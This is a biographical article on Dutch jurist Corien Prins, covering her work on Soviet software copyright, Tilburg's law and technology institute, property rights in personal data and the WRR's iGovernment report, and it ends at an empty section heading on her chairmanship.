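# Corien Prins: from computer law to chairing the Dutch government's scientific council

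## Who Corien Prins is, and her start in Soviet software law (to 1993)

Corien Prins (born 1961) is a Dutch jurist and the chair of the Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR), an independent body that advises the Dutch government on long-term questions that cut across ministries. She became chair on 1 April 2017 and still holds the post in December 2026. She leaves in January 2027, according to the government's notice on the succession, Rijksoverheid's *Benoeming nieuwe voorzitter WRR* (2026). She is also professor of law and informatization, the study of how digital technology and law affect each other, at Tilburg University. In an interview for the university's *Kick-off of the TAISIG Talks* (2022), she called the council her main position and said she took on all its advisory projects on digitalisation, including artificial intelligence.

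Her first subject was much narrower: how Soviet law should protect computer programs.

### The council she chairs

The WRR began in 1972 as a provisional council and became permanent under a 1976 Act, the *Instellingswet W.R.R.* (*Staatsblad*, 1976). The Act charges the council with giving the government scientifically grounded information about developments that may affect society in the longer term, and with setting out policy alternatives. It allows for five to eleven members. The prime minister nominates the members and the chair with the cabinet's agreement. The Crown appoints them for five years and may reappoint each of them once. Members are professors at Dutch universities, and the WRR (2017) stresses in a statement on its integrity that they are not subordinate to the prime minister's ministry.

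Members can therefore usually serve at most ten years, and the limit can be far lower for someone who fills a vacancy halfway through a term. An amending Act in the *Staatsblad* (2019) relaxed the rule for the chair. The Crown may now reappoint a chair twice if they took over within the last year of a predecessor's term. In its explanatory memorandum, *Wijziging van de Instellingswet W.R.R.* (2018), the government justified the change on grounds of continuity and put the maximum at eleven years. The memorandum does not name Prins, though she was chair at the time.

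Council members write the reports with the academic staff. Drafts go through staff and council meetings every two weeks, and the members are collectively responsible for the outcome, according to the WRR's *Organization*. A WRR report on digital technology therefore comes from the whole council, even when it covers the chair's own subject.

A report does not bind the government either. Under the 1976 Act, the council submits it through the prime minister, who must then inform the council of the cabinet's findings. The cabinet must hear the council on those findings if it asks, but no article obliges ministers to adopt a recommendation. The council's influence therefore has to come from the quality of its argument and from publicity, since the Act makes its reports public unless their content requires secrecy.

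### Law and Slavic languages at Leiden

Prins studied law and Slavic languages at Leiden University, according to Tilburg University's staff page. In the 2022 interview, she said she came to computers "by accident". She wanted to support herself after college and took a job as a student assistant in Leiden's newly established Department of Law and Computer Science. The subject was still small, covering software contracts, intellectual property and some privacy questions, and she remembered it as fairly straightforward.

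Her work on Soviet software law drew on both her degrees. By 1987 she had published a survey of software protection in Eastern Europe. In the following years she cited Soviet law journals in Russian, an unpublished decree and an unpublished bill, which a copyright lawyer without Russian could hardly have used. According to the WRR's *Appointment of new chairman of Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy* (2016), she obtained her doctorate at Leiden in 1991. Her thesis was *Computer program protection in the USSR* (1991).

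Kluwer published Prins's thesis in English as a book of about 400 pages in its Computer/law series, with the subtitle "A new era for socialist copyright law". The bookseller Schweitzer lists the publication date as 16 September 1991, about three months before the Soviet Union ceased to exist. Its listing includes an unsigned appraisal that calls the book the best in-depth study of a narrow topic of Soviet law in recent years and says it keeps its value despite the country's disappearance. That last remark must have been written after publication, so the appraisal probably comes from a review, but without a reviewer's name it is little better as evidence of the book's quality than a publisher's recommendation.

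### Copyright, or a law of its own

A computer program is awkward for the law because a person writes it, like a book, but it makes a machine do something, which is closer to what an invention does. Copyright suits the written text because it forbids others to copy it, but it does not protect the idea behind it. A competitor who works out the method and writes new code for it may well infringe nothing. A patent can protect a method, but Soviet rulings on patent law expressly excluded programs. That left a choice between stretching copyright to cover software and drafting a separate law for it, which lawyers call a *sui generis* system ("of its own kind").

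Prins described how the Soviet Union dealt with this choice in "The copyright status of computer programs - the Soviet solution", published in 1991 in *Компьютер. Человек. Общество* ("Computer, Human, Society"), a collection from the University of Tartu in Estonia. The collection went to press in March 1991, but the article seems to have been written in mid-1990, because it refers to several decisions as still expected that autumn.

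Her opening example is Tetris. Two Soviet hackers, as she calls them, had developed the game, and by the middle of 1990 it had sold four million copies in the United States alone, but they had received none of the profits. Prins gives two causes. Without copyright protection, the developers could not stop people from pirating the game inside the Soviet Union, and because the Soviets had no experience of what software was worth, Western companies made the money abroad. Only the first of these is a gap in copyright law. Still, in her account, the Soviets realized from the case that they needed effective copyright protection to enter the Western market.

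The West had by then largely chosen to protect software by copyright. The United States added programs to its copyright law in 1980, and Japan, West Germany, the United Kingdom and France followed in the summer of 1985. But it was still unclear how much a copyright covered. Courts had first dealt with plain copying of code. They now had to decide whether protection extended to a program's structure or the look of its screens, and American rulings diverged. The European Community could not agree on the related issue of reverse engineering, taking a program apart to learn how to build another that works with it. The French firm Bull and many smaller European companies wanted the law to permit this, while IBM and Digital expected it to lead to uncontrollable copying.

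Soviet jurists had moved in the opposite direction. The earliest writers accepted, with reservations, that copyright protected programs as scientific works. In the second half of the 1980s, most leading specialists preferred a separate law. According to the Tartu article, they thought programs were so unusual that they might undermine the traditional copyright system, and that copyright would protect only a program's form. They also objected that the existing rules caused difficulties over programs employees wrote as part of their job, did not set what authors should earn, and did not cover guaranteed quality.

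One of these jurists, Gel'b, outlined a separate law that would have protected a program's algorithm and structure as well as its code, which is more than copyright offers. The program would have to be new, effective and distinguishable from existing ones, and its maker would have to register it in a state file. Protection would last ten years, with ten more if the owner licensed the program to foreign users. Use for science and education would be free, as would use by the state where the national interest required it.

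The government did not adopt this approach. At a 1985 conference of the World Intellectual Property Organization, the Soviet delegation still said it was considering a separate system. A year later, a Soviet delegate told another international conference that copyright would be enough after some amendments. Prins records this change but hardly explains it. Foreign pressure is the obvious explanation, but the best-known example came later, in the trade agreement that presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed on 1 June 1990. It required both countries to protect programs as literary works, which gave Moscow a strong reason to stay with copyright. The Soviet Union wanted most-favoured-nation status, meaning the lowest American tariffs, and *U.S.S.R. Draft Laws on Inventive Activity* (1991) notes that intellectual property protection was a factor in the decision to grant it.

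### The 1988 decree

The first Soviet rules came on 30 November 1988, when the State Committee for Computer Technology and Informatics issued a temporary decree that recognised copyright in programs and was due to lapse on 1 January 1991. Authors acquired the right when they recorded a program on a machine-readable device. The decree therefore did not cover written specifications and other preparatory work, which can take up much of the effort in a software project.

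The decree also let the state compulsorily buy the copyright in any program of considerable importance to the national economy. Soviet copyright law already had a comparable provision in its Fundamental Principles of 1961. For a Western company, the clause meant that a more valuable program was at greater risk of compulsory purchase. Prins calls the provision very interesting and says it was unclear whether the state had ever used it.

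She was more critical of a rule that an author who had signed a contract with an organisation could not transfer the right of use to anyone else without written permission. She thought it reflected no understanding of the trade in packaged software, which a maker sells to thousands of users. The rule makes sense for a play or a novel with one publisher.

### The draft regulation and her objections

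Under a permanent solution then in preparation, the Soviet civil code principles would list programs among the works that copyright covers, and a special decree of the Council of Ministers would supply the detailed rules. A working committee had drafted those rules, and most of Prins's article is a commentary on the draft.

Some of it was recognisably Soviet. An employee who wrote a program at work kept the copyright, but the organisation that had ordered it held the right to use and change it. If the organisation did nothing with the program for three years, the employee could offer the right of use elsewhere. Registration was voluntary, though it would count as evidence in a dispute over authorship. An earlier version had allowed people to use a program to create another one, which would have made reverse engineering possible, but the final draft dropped this provision.

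Prins's first objection was to the draft's definitions of "computer program", "source code", "object code", "algorithm" and several other terms. She expected technical change to make all of them outdated, so that the legislature would soon have to start again. This worry is common in technology law, but here it looks somewhat overstated. The American statute of 1980, which she quotes without criticism, also defines a program, as "a set of statements or instructions" that a computer uses to bring about a certain result, and that wording was still in the statute decades later. Definitions based on what a program does seem to go out of date more slowly than those tied to particular equipment, and the Soviet definition of a program was mostly based on what a program does.

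Prins also objected to the rights the draft gave users. A lawful user could run the program for "personal needs" and make as many back-up and working copies as those needs required. A user might argue that this included running one purchased copy across a whole network. These rights would have breached the agreement that the Soviet Union had just signed with the United States, which let the owner of a copy make only one more, and only for archival purposes or where it was essential for using the program. The draft would also have breached the agreement by not classifying programs as literary works.

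The draft also required a copyright mark on every copy. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, does not let its members make protection depend on such formalities, so the Soviet Union would have to drop the requirement to join.

The draft also excluded algorithms from protection, as Japanese law did. It defined an algorithm as "a combination of formal rules and instructions" that determines how to reach a required aim. Prins pointed out that the same words could describe a whole program, so a broad reading would exclude the programs that the regulation was meant to protect. She added that a particular combination of rules may take much creative thought and may be detailed enough to deserve copyright. She believed that what counted as an algorithm would depend partly on the commercial and social interests at stake.

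The draft left an author's pay largely to agreement between the parties, but Prins expected the State Committee to try to impose fixed royalty percentages, which she thought could not suit the variety of programs on the market.

The article ends with a few lines on enforcement. Prins writes that the Soviet court system was very weak and its judges were poorly placed to enforce the law, so improving enforcement was much more important than introducing specific rules for software. She gives no cases or figures to support this, but it bears on her own objections. If the legislature removes the definitions and leaves the word "algorithm" open, judges have to decide case by case what the law protects. American courts were doing that, with mixed results. By her account, Soviet courts were much less able to, and the article does not say who else should do it.

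The Soviet Union dissolved before anyone could test its solution for long. Prins had also written *Software protection* (1991), a short article on what software protection meant for trade between East and West, and she now continued her work on the subject in the new Russian state. With Irina Savel'eva she published *Computer Program Copyright Law in the Russian Federation* (1993) in the *Review of Central and East European Law*. Savel'eva was very probably the co-author of the 1990 Russian publication in which Prins had found the text of the draft regulation. Their subtitle, "International Experience and Russian Reality", contrasts foreign models with local conditions, as the end of the Tartu article had done.

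## Building law and technology research at Tilburg (1994–2008)

Prins has been a professor at Tilburg University since 1994. Her field there, law and informatization, covers contracts, crime, privacy and government records, a much wider range than the software copyright of her thesis. English versions of her title vary, and Univers, the university's newspaper, called her Professor of Law and Digitalization when it reported her appointment as a University Professor, a cross-faculty role that began on 1 March 2025.

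### The institute and the journal

In 1995 she founded the research group that is now the Tilburg Institute for Law, Technology, and Society (TILT), according to Tilburg University. The group took that name later, and in 1998 she was still publishing from the Center for Law, Public Administration and Informatization. *TILT Institute for Law, Technology, and Society*, an undated profile by the European research network FIDIS, puts the staff at 25 researchers, who combined law with ethics and social science and also studied biotechnology. In 2019 TILT merged with TILEC, Tilburg's centre for law and economics, to form a department of the law school. The university's profile on citizenscience.eu, *Tilburg University*, puts the number of researchers at over 50.

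In 1989, before the institute existed and two years before her doctorate, Prins founded the *EDI Law Review*, a journal she led as editor-in-chief until 2002. EDI stands for electronic data interchange, in which two companies' computers send each other orders, invoices and other business documents in a fixed format. For example, a shop's stock system can order more coffee when it runs low, and the supplier's system can accept the order and later send the bill, without anyone at either company having to read the messages. Contract law normally requires an agreement between two parties, and many of its rules were written for signed paper documents. Lawyers therefore had to work out when such an exchange made a contract and who bore the loss if a computer ordered too much.

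### Old rules on a new network

Prins wrote in *Information and Communication Technology* (1998), her Dutch report for an international congress of comparative law, that large chain stores no longer needed people for stock management, ordering or invoicing. The report covers much more than trade. She saw the internet as subject to law, but considered the traditional rules "irrelevant, problematic, or, at best, ambiguous and unpredictable" there.

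Copyright was one example, because a person can read a printed book without copying it, but a computer has to copy a text to display it. If courts strictly applied the author's right to control reproduction, almost any use of a digital work would need permission. Prins cited a 1997 Dutch study whose author wanted to replace the separate reproduction right with a broad right over communication to the public.

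The Dutch Criminal Code gave printers and publishers a special defence, based on the freedom of communication. It was unclear whether an internet provider could use it, because no court had decided whether "printing press" could mean anything other than the machine. The government had meanwhile proposed to rewrite article 13 of the constitution so that it would protect "communication" in general, including forms that did not yet exist. Prins was surprised that the proposal would also let the legislature restrict the right by statute, whereas the existing text required a court order.

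She also described a problem that no rewording of Dutch law could solve. If CP'86, a Dutch extreme-right organisation, published racist remarks through an American provider and uploaded them from Belgium or Germany, the remarks would be an offence under the Dutch code, but it would be unclear where the offence took place and whether the Netherlands could prosecute.

### Testing the slogans

Governments and international organisations had adopted a few short principles for such cases. One was "what holds off-line, must hold on-line". Another was that rules should be technology-neutral, meaning that they should not depend on any particular device or system. Prins and three Tilburg colleagues, Bert-Jaap Koops, Miriam Lips and Maurice Schellekens, edited *Starting Points for ICT Regulation* (2006), a book that examined these principles one by one and called them "policy one-liners" in its subtitle.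 ICT stands for information and communication technology.

Lips began with an inventory of the principles in use in the United States, Europe, Singapore, Japan and Australia, and in bodies such as the OECD and the World Trade Organization. The contributors then asked where most of these principles came from, what they meant, when they should apply and what they ought to mean.

Schellekens examined the slogan that what holds offline should also hold online. Copyright shows why the slogan needed clarifying. Under the same rule on reproduction, a person can read a printed book freely but needs permission to read a digital one. A government that wants equal results may therefore have to write different rules for the two. The slogan does not specify whether the rules or the results should be equal.

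In *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* (2006), Koops examined electronic signatures, the constitutional secrecy of communications and the misuse of devices, and concluded that lawmakers must trade off rules abstract enough to last against rules clear enough for people to know what the law requires of them now. How technology-neutral a rule should be depends on its goal, how fast the technology is changing, how urgently people need certainty and how much room there is for interpretation. Koops suggested spreading rules over several levels of legislation, using open-ended wording, or mixing abstract and concrete rules and reviewing them periodically. His position is more useful than Prins's 1991 complaint that legal definitions date quickly, because he accepts that a precise definition can be worth having for a while.

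Prins wrote the chapter on whether states should regulate ICT internationally, using copyright, domain names, data protection and cross-border law enforcement as her cases. She discussed reasons for harmonisation, which include legal certainty, effective enforcement, the interests of developing countries and the danger of a race to the bottom, in which countries compete by lowering their standards. She also examined its limits, such as the nature of the issue and of the differences between national solutions. The CP'86 example illustrates those limits, because a common rule would help the Dutch prosecutor only if the United States also treated racist remarks as a crime, and its constitutional protection of speech mostly rules that out.

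The editors printed replies from three outside scholars. Herbert Burkert of the University of St. Gallen listed technological neutrality, internationalisation and self-regulation among four "myths" about regulating the information society. Yves Poullet of Namur discussed co-regulation, in which governments and private parties make rules together. Dan Burk of the University of Minnesota responded specifically to Prins's chapter and discussed law as a product and as a standard. In their conclusion, Schellekens, Koops and Prins considered using the principles as a procedural checklist. That would be a modest role, since officials would know which questions to ask but would still have to work out the answers.

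### Should people own their data?

In the same years Prins was working on a more radical idea, that people should have a property right in the data about them. She published an article on it in 2004 and presented *Privacy, Property and the Commodification of Our Identities* (2005) at a workshop in Edinburgh. She then published an article in the online journal SCRIPTed, *When personal data, behavior and virtual identities become a commodity* (2006), and a long book chapter, *Property and Privacy* (2006), in which she examined the arguments in detail and added a European view to a mostly American debate.

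She observed in the chapter that companies already behaved as if they owned personal data. When the American online toy shop Toysmart went bankrupt, it advertised its list of 250,000 customers for sale, although it had promised never to pass on their details. The list was its only remaining asset of any value to creditors. A Disney subsidiary offered $50,000 to buy the list and destroy it, and in 2001 a judge approved the payment but had Toysmart destroy the list instead. The law also gave companies some reason to think the data were theirs. A European directive granted exclusive rights to businesses that had invested in compiling a database, and British law made it a crime to steal personal data from the company that held them, without mentioning the person the data described.

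Supporters of a property right in personal data compared data collection to pollution, because a company keeps the profit while other people bear the loss of privacy. If the company had to pay for the data, it might collect less. People could also bargain for money or better service, and software could attach their conditions to the data, much as record companies used software to restrict copying. Supporters also pointed out that celebrities could already sell rights in their name and image. Prins's example is the wedding of Michael Douglas and Catherine Zeta-Jones, who had sold exclusive coverage to the magazine *OK!* before its rival *Hello!* printed unauthorised photographs. An English court ordered *Hello!* to pay *OK!* £1,033,156, and the couple received £50 each under the Data Protection Act.

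Many Europeans would have objected that privacy is a human right and therefore not for sale, but Prins thought this objection weaker than it looked. The European Court of Human Rights had held that "possessions" need not be physical goods. And the European data protection directive of 1995, unlike several consumer and copyright directives, did not state that its protection was mandatory. She concluded that people were free to make contracts about their data, within the general rules that protect weaker parties. Her conclusion rests heavily on the lack of such a statement in the directive, but Lucas Bergkamp, a lawyer she cites, thought nobody could waive the rights it gave. Prins added that the directive did not make people owners of their data. It let companies process data as long as they did so fairly.

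She was much less convinced that ownership would help. Online businesses offer take-it-or-leave-it terms, so people who wanted the service would sign away their new right. Ownership would not protect people against the state, which does not have to bargain. It might also make matters worse, because data with a legal price would be more attractive to collect.

The right would also be hard to define. The American scholar Mark Lemley had asked whether he owned the price at which he bought his Microsoft shares, and if so, whether the *Wall Street Journal* could still print stock prices. Genetic data describe a whole family, whose members may disagree about selling them. The legislature would have to list permitted and forbidden uses, and Prins suspected that the result would closely resemble the directive Europe already had. She also did not think the comparison with copyright worked. Copyright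 rewards people for creating something, whereas personal data come into being anyway, and the purpose of protecting them is to limit their collection and use.

Most of these objections came from other writers, while Prins's own argument starts from how companies profile people. They combine data about many people in a statistical model, use the model to assign someone to a group, and treat that person accordingly. They seldom look at one person's address or purchase by itself. A recommendation system might infer from a user's searches and purchases on health sites that the user has a certain disease. Owning each piece of data doesn't give the user control over that inference. Prins called it "an illusion" to think that a property right would limit the use of personal data.

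She wanted instruments that would let people see how organisations combine data, who classifies people, on what basis and for what purpose. She also wanted people to be able to contest a classification, object to certain uses and ask for alternatives. Since companies own the models, profiles and algorithms, she argued for a debate on whether these belong in the public domain.

Her alternative identifies the problem better than the property proposal does, but it is much less developed. Prins presented it as a subject for discussion, not a draft rule. It is also open to one of her own objections. She thought consumers could hardly understand what online businesses did with their data, and a published algorithm would be even harder for most of them to follow. Disclosure would probably help them only if a regulator, court or researcher could examine the model on their behalf.

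The abstract of the SCRIPTed article is more favourable to property. According to it, data protection law is good on paper but may in practice protect people on a transnational internet less than some property systems would. In both texts, what a property right would achieve matters more than whether privacy can be property in principle. She continued the argument in *Selling My Soul to the Digital World?* (2009), where she wrote that the concept of personal data protection was losing its significance as companies turned people's behaviour into knowledge about their habits and social identity.

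### Her doctoral students

Prins has supervised more than 25 doctoral students, according to Tilburg University. Some of her early students chose subjects that became central to debates about artificial intelligence. Matthijssen (1999) wrote on knowledge-based legal databases, which use a computer model of legal knowledge to help lawyers find what they need. Prins returned to the relation between legal reasoning and machines much later, in her work on AI in the courts.

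Schreuders (2001) studied data mining, the automated search for patterns in large collections of data, and its consequences for privacy. Custers (2004) wrote on group profiling, which attributes characteristics to people because they belong to a group. Both subjects involve a weakness in data protection law. The law covers information about identifiable people, but a profile of a postcode or an age group can lead someone to pay more for insurance even if it identifies nobody. In her 2006 chapter, Prins mentioned Anton Vedder's proposal for "categorical privacy", which would extend protection to this kind of information.

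In *Pricing privacy*, a later paper on the trade in data, Malgieri and Custers (2018) examined a right for people to know what their personal data are worth. Such a right would give people some of the visibility Prins wanted, but it would show them only the value of their data, not the conclusions companies draw from the data.

The most direct disagreement with Prins came from Nadezhda Purtova, who defended her thesis, *Property Rights in Personal Data*, at Tilburg on 16 February 2011. Prins supervised the thesis with Paul de Hert, who had rejected a property approach ten years earlier. Purtova started from a view close to Prins's, that the information industry treats personal data as its property and that people routinely exchange their data for money, goods and services. She concluded from this that European law should make personal data an object of property. She received her doctorate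 cum laude, according to her profile at Utrecht University.

Purtova went further in a later article, *Illusion of Personal Data as No One's Property*. Opponents of property rights in personal data often assume that data are non-rivalrous, meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. Purtova argued that this no longer holds once platforms harvest the data, because a platform can shut out both its competitors and the people the data describe. If she is right, denying individuals a property right leaves the data with whichever company collected them, rather than keeping them free for all.

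This weakens Prins's 2006 argument that personal data were so widely available that, for practical purposes, they seemed to belong to the public domain. That is hard to maintain about data that a few platforms keep to themselves. Her objection about bargaining holds up better, because a platform that can exclude everyone else has even less reason to negotiate. A user who legally owned the data would probably still have to accept the platform's terms or do without the service.

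## From adviser on digital government to chair of the council (2008–2017)

In 2008 Prins stepped down as head of TILT and became a member of the WRR, a position she held until 2013. She had already pointed out that people would not be protected against the state by owning their data. At the council, the state became her main subject. She headed the project that produced *iOverheid*, a report on how digital technology was changing Dutch government. The WRR presented it to Piet Hein Donner, the minister of the interior, on 15 March 2011.

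The English edition, *iGovernment* (2011), is by Prins, Dennis Broeders, Henk Griffioen, Anne-Greet Keizer and Esther Keymolen. Broeders coordinated the project, and the team also included Colette Cuijpers, whose doctorate Prins had supervised. Prins had more influence on the text than the other council members, but it went to the government as the advice of all seven. The team also commissioned background studies, some of which appeared under their writers' own names in *De staat van informatie* (2011), edited by Prins, Broeders and Cuijpers. Prins and Keymolen wrote a study of the national index of young people at risk.

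### One system at a time

Dutch policymakers still used the term eGovernment, meaning a government that offers services electronically, such as permit applications on a website. Prins and her colleagues considered this description out of date. Agencies now also used digital systems for care, such as spotting children at risk, and for control, such as checking travellers and benefit claims. The information that moved between these systems had become more important than any single system. Prins and her colleagues called the result iGovernment, with the "i" standing for information.

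Nobody had decided to create it. A ministry proposes one system for one purpose, and parliament debates it on that basis. There is nearly always a good reason to approve it, usually security or efficiency. The study found that politicians trusted technology a great deal and saw it as a mere tool. Credible evaluations were rare, and the debate was mostly about whether a system was secure, as with the public transport chip card, or how much money a failed project had cost.

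Once a system exists, people find other uses for it, a gradual extension known as function creep. The police used automatic number-plate recognition to investigate crime. Other services used it to monitor waste transport, check whether taxi drivers took their breaks, manage traffic and collect taxes. The citizen service number, a unique number for each person, made it easier to combine records from different organisations. When a bill proposed a lock to stop drunk people from starting their cars, senators asked whether the register of drunk drivers would one day connect to electronic patient records. The health minister replied that it would not. The authors observed more generally that politicians often rule out an extension they know is likely to come.

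Information also becomes less reliable as it moves. A youth worker's note makes sense to another youth worker, but an official in a different service may read it differently. A computer may also combine the note with other data into a risk profile, which the official sees without the doubts behind it.

Finally, the report argued that nobody was responsible for the accuracy of information along its whole route from one policy field to another, because ministries, parliamentary committees and regulators each covered only their own field. It rejected the comparison with Big Brother because there was "no evil genius" with a plan. Each link was a deliberate political choice, but nobody had chosen the system as a whole or set limits on it.

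The limits that did exist could depend on one organisation's judgement. The tax authority once withdrew from a local partnership that wanted to clear a travellers' camp, because it did not think it had the right to share sensitive information with an electricity company and other private parties. If it had agreed, the exchange would have gone ahead without public discussion.

### Thirteen years as someone else

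Ron Kowsoleea was the best-known victim of this arrangement. A drug addict with a criminal history passed himself off as Kowsoleea, and police and other government databases then listed Kowsoleea as a hard-drugs criminal for thirteen years. He received fines and court summonses, and officers arrested him at Schiphol Airport. Tax investigators raided his home while his two children were there.

The National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about Dutch public bodies, reported in 2008 that police forces, courts and border guards had struggled to get the false entries deleted. Even the Ombudsman's office could not trace the whole chain of exchanges, and it admitted that a permanent correction was impossible.

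The case is extreme, and it began with fraud, which Prins and colleagues called a relatively minor phenomenon at the time. But Kowsoleea stayed in trouble because nobody had the power to correct every copy of the error, and someone with an ordinary mistake in their file would face the same problem. Mistakes were common. A study by the city of Amsterdam had found errors in 7.3 per cent of the addresses in its population register, though this figure does not show how many caused harm.

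### Three kinds of principle

The authors wanted politicians to weigh each new system, and each new link, against three kinds of principle.

- **Driving principles** are the reasons for digitising something: effectiveness, efficiency and security.
- **Underpinning principles** protect the individual: privacy and freedom of choice. The Dutch word, *verankerend*, means "anchoring".
- **Process-based principles** make it possible to check how government has weighed the other two: transparency and accountability.

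The index of young people at risk shows how these principles work together. It records which organisations have reported concerns about a child. The driving principle is safety, since a teacher and a social worker may each know only part of what is wrong. The underpinning principle is the family's privacy. Transparency means that the parents can find out about a report. Accountability means that someone must answer for what happens next. The association of Dutch municipalities had asked for this and wanted the law to make clear who could take binding decisions when an organisation failed to act.

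None of the principles automatically comes first. Too much privacy may mean that nobody notices a child in danger. According to the report, a calculation could not settle the matter either, because efficiency and freedom have no common unit, and a cost-benefit analysis tends to favour whatever is easiest to count. The report called on government to argue for its choice in public and admit any loss of privacy.

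They also attached "warning flags" to three ways of handling information: sharing it in a network, combining it into new information or profiles, and using it to act against a risk before anything has happened. A flag meant that officials should check the quality of the information and who was responsible for it, not that the practice was forbidden. Prins had made a similar point about companies' profiles in 2006. A mistaken profile matters more when a government uses it than when a company does, because customers can at least go to another company.

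### Four new arrangements

Prins and colleagues proposed a permanent committee that would report to parliament every year on "the state of information" and look at links between systems across all ministries. An "iPlatform" would be a single website where people could see what records government held on them, see who had access and why, and correct their data. An "iAuthority" would deal with cases like Kowsoleea's and could order every organisation in the network to correct an error. Without that power, they wrote, it would get the same run-around as the citizen.

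The fourth proposal, on buying technology, was that the government should leave most technical work to outside companies and invest in people who understood how policy, its implementation and technology fit together. Such people were clearly needed, but a government with little technical knowledge of its own has trouble judging what its suppliers tell it. The advice would probably have increased the dependence on technology companies that Prins later warned about.

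The report left it to politicians to decide where iGovernment should stop. It compared its aim to that of *Limits to Growth*, the Club of Rome's report, whose value it saw in putting the environment on the political agenda rather than in its predictions. This is a reasonable division of work for an advisory council, but it also meant that a minister could agree with the whole analysis without giving up any databases.

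### The government agrees and declines

The cabinet replied on 25 October 2011. In *Kabinetsreactie op WRR-rapport iOverheid*, Donner (2011) accepted that digitisation had changed society fundamentally and that the three flagged processes needed extra care, but he declined to set up the proposed committee, platform or authority. He argued that new institutions might suggest that the government had dealt with the problem, when existing ones had to change their own thinking. *iOverheid* had made this answer easier by stating that the transformation mattered more than the particular institutions it proposed.

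Donner also declined to adopt the three kinds of principle as a new framework, because he thought existing law already covered them. The European Convention on Human Rights lets a state interfere with private life only for certain aims, such as security, and only if the measure is proportionate. The Dutch data protection act elaborated the same test. Donner wanted to give the principles their proper weight within that test.

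He also doubted how much a national government could control. He recalled that after the invention of printing, the authorities had tried to keep control by licensing printers, which had soon proved impossible. The government would therefore put its own systems in order and equip citizens to protect themselves.

As a result, plans for large government ICT projects would have to state whether the project involved privacy-sensitive data or linked data from different sources, and whether it needed a privacy impact assessment, a study of its likely effects on privacy. The government would also examine whether its existing website MijnOverheid could, much like the iPlatform, show people which organisations exchanged their data and let them request corrections.

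There was no equivalent of the iAuthority. For disputes between conflicting records, Donner referred people to the Ombudsman, the courts and a helpdesk for identity fraud. He saw no reason yet for a new procedure because nobody knew how large the problem was, and figures were indeed lacking. But the Ombudsman had already tried and failed to solve the Kowsoleea case, and Donner, whose letter expressly left individual cases aside, did not explain why the next victim would fare better. Prins and colleagues had also warned against making citizens responsible for errors in systems they could not change.

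A parliamentary committee debated the reply on 1 March 2012, as recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een algemeen overleg* (2012). Sharon Gesthuizen of the Socialist Party had at first agreed that no new body was necessary, but she found no real drive in the government's talk of inner awareness and now leaned towards the permanent committee. Arjan El Fassed of the green party GroenLinks supported the iAuthority. Ger Koopmans, a Christian Democrat, described a street in Rotterdam whose residents had been stuck between the population register and the tax authority until a member of parliament intervened forcefully, which he did not think was a job for members of parliament.

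Donner's successor, Liesbeth Spies, was reluctant to start anything new before the government had delivered what it had promised. She called the right to see and correct one's data fundamental, but expected the work on it to take several years. The study of MijnOverheid, which Donner had promised for the middle of 2012, was now due in September.

### A lawyer's objections

The most detailed criticism came from Egbert Dommering, an emeritus professor of information law at the University of Amsterdam. In *Het bestuur als de tovenaarsleerling van ICT* ("The administration as ICT's sorcerer's apprentice"), he thought it very important that the WRR had put the subject on the political agenda. He added that the Rathenau Instituut, which studies the social effects of technology, had done so first, with a 2010 report on government databases.

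He found the word "principles" confusing. He argued that efficiency is a force that pushes government towards technology, not a norm it ought to obey, and that privacy is a fundamental right, which ranks above a principle. He saw transparency as part of the right to privacy, and thought accountability should apply to the whole process.

The wording matters because it affects who has to make the case. The government has to justify any interference with privacy if it is a right, but if it is one of several principles to be weighed, the person who wants to keep it has to show that it weighs enough. The authors knew that security usually won such comparisons, so it is odd that they gave the two sides similar names. In their defence, they were describing how politicians decide, often long before a court applies any test, and the model does not replace that test. In a presentation to senators,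 Prins (2025), in *Kennismaking Vaste Commissie Digitalisering Eerste Kamer*, still recommended the three kinds of principle as a help in weighing interests.

Dommering also thought the report paid too little attention to government's responsibility for what private companies do with data. The report had mostly left this to an afterword, which mentioned the power of Google, Facebook and Apple. In *De iSamenleving de maat meten*, Prins and Broeders (2011) went on to discuss what the report meant for the wider information society.

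He was harder on the government. He found its reply too light for such an urgent problem and said that the rights it promised to explore were mostly in the data protection act already. He asked why it did not require an evaluation of every system after some time in use, since function creep sets in only once a system is running. He also noticed how quickly public attention turned to security after a 2011 breach at DigiNotar, a company whose certificates confirmed the authenticity of government websites, and he feared that security would crowd out every other question. The WRR had made the same complaint in its notice *iGovernment available in English* (2011), writing that politicians and administrators thought too much about technology and too little about information flows.

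### Academies, boards and a deanship

The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences (KNAW), which advises the government on science, elected Prins a member in 2009, early in her time at the council. The academy's members choose new ones for their scientific achievements, and she was one of 28 that year, according to the Dutch computing magazine Computable. From 2010 to April 2017 she also belonged to the academy's Social Science Council, which advises on the social sciences, and she chaired it in her later years there.

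In 2011 the trade association ICT~Office gave her the ICT Personality Award for her contribution to *iOverheid*. According to Computable, the association praised the report for judging technology by its use and its place in an organisation. The association attributed the report's views to Prins, although the whole council had adopted the text.

She was on the supervisory board of Erasmus University Rotterdam, which oversees the university's management, from 2012 to June 2020. Tilburg University lists her as the board's chair for the whole period. But when Tilburg and the WRR announced her WRR appointment in 2016, both called her a member of the board, so she may have chaired it for only part of that time, if at all.

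When her council membership ended in 2013, she became dean of Tilburg Law School, which TILT was part of. From 2014 to October 2024 she was also an editor of the *Nederlands Juristenblad*, a general journal for Dutch lawyers. In 2015 she joined two more learned bodies, the Royal Holland Society of Sciences and Humanities in February and the Netherlands Academy of Technology and Innovation (AcTI) in March. AcTI promotes the use of technological knowledge in society.

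Prins also held two positions related to *iOverheid*. She was a member of the Cyber Security Council, which advises the Dutch government on digital security, and sat on the board of the Rathenau Instituut, whose work on databases Dommering had praised.

She also received the prize of the Dutch lawyers' association NJV. The prize goes to a lawyer whose practical work has made a special contribution to developing or applying the law. Under the jury's terms of reference, this contribution should be mainly in deeds, not in writing (NJV, 2020), which fits her advisory work better than her articles.

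On 16 December 2016 the Dutch cabinet backed the prime minister's plan to nominate Prins as chair of the WRR, according to Tilburg University's *Prof. Corien Prins to become Chairman of Scientific Council for Government Policy* (2016). She succeeded André Knottnerus, who had chaired the council when it adopted *iOverheid* and whose term was ending. Prins remained dean until she took over on 1 April 2017 and left the Social Science Council the same day.

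## Chairing the council: digital disruption, AI and digital dependence (2017–2026)

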